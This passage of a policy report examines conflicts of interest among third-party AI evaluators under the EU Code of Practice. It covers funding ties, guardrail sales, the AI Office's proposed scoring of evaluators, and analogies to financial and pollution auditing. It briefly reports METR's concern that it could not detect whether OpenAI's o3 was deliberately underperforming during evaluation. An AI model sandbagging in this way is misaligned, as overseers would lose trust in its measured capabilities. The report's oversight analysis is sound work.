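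A stake held by a developer itself would be more serious. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, an American company that studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the shares. If Anthropic does still hold them, Goodfire's assessors would be examining a competitor of one of their owners and might be too harsh.

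The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose such a stake but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with American heart associations' rules for the panels that write treatment guidelines. Those rules count a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant, and a panel member with one may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. A similar rule would be easy to write for AI testing. Staff without such ties could decide how to score the models concerned, though a startup with five evaluators might not have enough of them.

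### Public grants

Public funders don't usually sell AI models, so they have less reason than Google to care who ranks first. Their money can still influence a company. A startup that hopes for another grant has a reason to show that its project succeeded, and a government may want its national developers to do well.

Giskard's project summary on CORDIS describes the European Innovation Council's support as "crucially needed" for the company's plans around the AI Act. Such language is common in grant applications, but it does show the more likely bias, which is toward presenting compliance as something software can measure. LatticeFlow AI, which described its Innosuisse project as a way to validate AI against standards like the Act, had the same incentive.

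A bias toward European models is easier to look for, and the published evidence points against one. Giskard criticised Mistral's reasoning models for harmful advice, and Mistral-7B had one of the lowest overall scores in COMPL-AI. This doesn't rule out that a public funder asked for something, but no distortion has been documented.

The European Commission finances companies through the European Innovation Council and supervises model developers through the AI Office. Companies it funds might hesitate to publish results that make the AI Act look unworkable. This effect is probably weak, because different parts of the Commission run the funding and the supervision, and the money came before the AI Office had any power to enforce the rules.

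### Selling the cure along with the test

A tester paid by the company it tests has an incentive to be lenient. If the tester also sells guardrails, it benefits from finding many faults in the first scan, which encourages the customer to buy them, and few in the scan after the purchase, which suggests that they work.

Giskard, LatticeFlow AI and White Circle all sell some form of protection or supervision. A study such as KillBench also advertises White Circle's guardrail. The study may still be accurate, but a firm with this business model has little reason to publish results showing that models behave well.

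Giskard's older scanner reported faults that weren't there, but it also missed real ones, so its errors don't suggest a deliberate attempt to frighten customers. For the three main firms, this distortion too is only a possibility.

A customer can protect itself cheaply by having one firm test the application and buying the guardrail from another, or by testing the guardrail on attacks its maker has never seen. It should also read a sample of the reported failures before buying anything.

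### The AI Office's proposed scoring of evaluators

The Code of Practice requires external evaluators to be qualified and independent but lets each provider decide whether a candidate meets those requirements. The AI Office wants to make that judgement more uniform. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators on both qualities. For the workshop, it selected 20 organisations with experience in model evaluation or AI governance, and experts from 19 took part.

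The proposal follows the Code in considering the provider's financial, managerial and operational influence on evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report of 21 October, evaluators also need to understand the risk in question and have the skills to assess it. Workshop participants were positive overall but had some questions and concerns. They suggested clarifications to the scoring and commented in particular on the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in the report, and describes its views as open to change.

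A firm's rating depends heavily on how the AI Office combines the scores. If a scheme averaged two scores out of five, an expert firm owned by the developer might get five for qualification and one for independence, while a competent and fairly independent firm might get three for each. Both would average three, although the Code would exclude the first. COMPL-AI's overall score has the same problem, and the solution is to set a minimum for each quality.

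Operational influence is the least obvious of the three kinds. An evaluator may take no money from a developer and still depend on it for access to the model. METR said that in its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results and couldn't reliably detect whether the model was deliberately underperforming. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cited this to argue for deeper access. Phare and KillBench avoid most of this dependence by testing models from outside, but this also limits what they can find.

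Developers can also influence evaluators through the prospect of future access or jobs. Bak-Coleman notes that the employment question on the AEF-1 checklist covers only staff who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so a recent employee or someone with a job offer can truthfully answer no. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the entry for simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, so a careful reader could find out about them. Scientific journals' disclosure rules commonly cover earlier ties too. *PNAS*, for instance, counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

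The proposed scoring applies to evaluators whom providers hire under the Code. It doesn't apply to the AI Office's scientific panel or to experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop. A separate regulation covers the experts the Commission appoints. The Future of Life Institute objected that the independence test in the draft regulation, which covered ownership, management and 12 months of contracts, was weaker than the rules of other EU agencies. The Commission has since adopted the regulation (EUR-Lex).

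Who would do the grading is also undecided. The think tank interface had earlier called for the AI Office to accredit evaluators for competence and independence. A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will discuss the question for evaluators who work inside a company for long periods with employee-like access. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November, the European Commission asks whether there should be public tiers of evaluators and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should assign them.

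Two of the other topics on the list could significantly affect small firms. One is how to count work covered by confidentiality agreements. If graders could take it into account, a company like PRISM Eval might get credit for red teaming that it isn't allowed to mention in public. The other is a set of extra safeguards, such as cooling-off periods between jobs and regular rotation of individual evaluators. A startup with four people who know how to break models can't rotate its staff as easily as Capgemini can.

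### Applying the criteria to the firms

The table pairs each firm with a developer because the Code's test is whether an evaluator is independent of a particular provider. "Open" means that the public facts don't settle the point and someone would have to ask.

| Evaluator and developer | Financial | Managerial | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giskard and Google | Google DeepMind supported Phare. Open: its share of Giskard's income | No known role for Google in running Giskard. Open: terms of the sponsorship | Giskard's researchers wrote the benchmark; developers see results early |
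| Giskard and another developer | Open: sales to that developer | Open: investors' other interests | As for Google |
| LatticeFlow AI and a leading developer | The company says that such developers trust it. Open: which of them pay, and how much | Open: investors' rights and other interests | COMPL-AI's code is public. Open: terms of private tests |
| PRISM Eval and Amazon | Amazon published test results. Open: whether it paid for them | Open: shareholders and directors | Open: who chose the tests and approved publication |
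| White Circle and OpenAI or Anthropic | Employees of both have invested. Open: size of the stakes | Open: any board seats or vetoes | White Circle published KillBench itself. Open: any special access |

Giskard's link to Google is the clearest obstacle in the table. Even if the sponsorship was small, Google would find it hard to argue that Giskard has no financial ties to it, and would be wise to appoint someone else for an evaluation under the Code. The link doesn't affect whether Giskard could test a model from Anthropic or Mistral, except that it would then be testing a competitor of its sponsor.

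Firms could resolve most of the open points in the financial column by publishing a few percentages. Transluce, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, already does this. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees and 32% from that of Anthropic employees, all as unconditional donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

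A nonprofit isn't automatically more independent of AI developers than a startup. More than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people at two developers, while a commercial firm with 50 banks as customers might depend on developers for much less. LatticeFlow AI and Giskard could also get a smaller share of their revenue from developers, because most of their known customers deploy AI and don't develop leading models. PRISM Eval's speciality makes developers its likely customers, so it has more need to show that it doesn't depend on any single one of them to stay in business.

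### The comparison with financial auditing

Companies have paid the auditors who check their accounts for more than a century. *Independent Evaluations*, by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, draws on such experience when it argues that self-assessment of AI is unlikely to be enough and that outside checks have proved necessary in other fields. Payment by the tested company is therefore no reason to dismiss a test, though in auditing it is the rules around the fee that protect the auditor's independence.

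The EU's 2014 regulation on auditing listed companies, banks and insurers (No 537/2014) is a useful model. It forbids fees that depend on the outcome and bars auditors from selling their clients many other services. As a rule, a company must change its audit firm after ten years. If one client provides more than 15% of an auditor's fees for three years in a row, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss with it how to protect the auditor's independence.

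A firm that specialises in testing leading models would struggle with the 15% rule. If all its income came equally from developers, it would need at least seven as clients, because six would each provide 16.7% and seven would each provide 14.3%. If only 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, as the Code's lead drafters expected, the firm would have to win about half the market or more to avoid a warning. A testing company with many ordinary customers would not have this problem, which is an argument for letting evaluators sell other products to other clients.

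The ban on other services would hurt the firms more. It would stop a firm from both evaluating a developer's model and selling that developer a guardrail or a subscription. With each large developer, LatticeFlow AI and Giskard would have to choose between one careful evaluation and years of software sales, and the software would often bring in more money.

Unlike AI testers, auditors compare accounts with detailed standards, and public authorities inspect their work. There is no official threshold for robustness, so a lenient judgement is harder to recognise, even for an honest tester reviewing its own work.

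The best evidence on how payment affects inspectors comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

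The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Findings from factory chimneys also may not carry over to language models. But the result supports Anthropic's remark that pooled funding would be better. Repeat measurements would also be easier in AI than in a factory, because a second tester can rerun saved attacks on the same version of a model in an afternoon.

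In a European version, providers would pay into a common fund, and the AI Office or another body would assign a qualified evaluator to each model. A small firm could then report bad results without risking its next contract. Developers could no longer choose testers they already know, which might make the testing somewhat worse, because OpenAI's red teamers, for example, get better at attacking its models over several launches.
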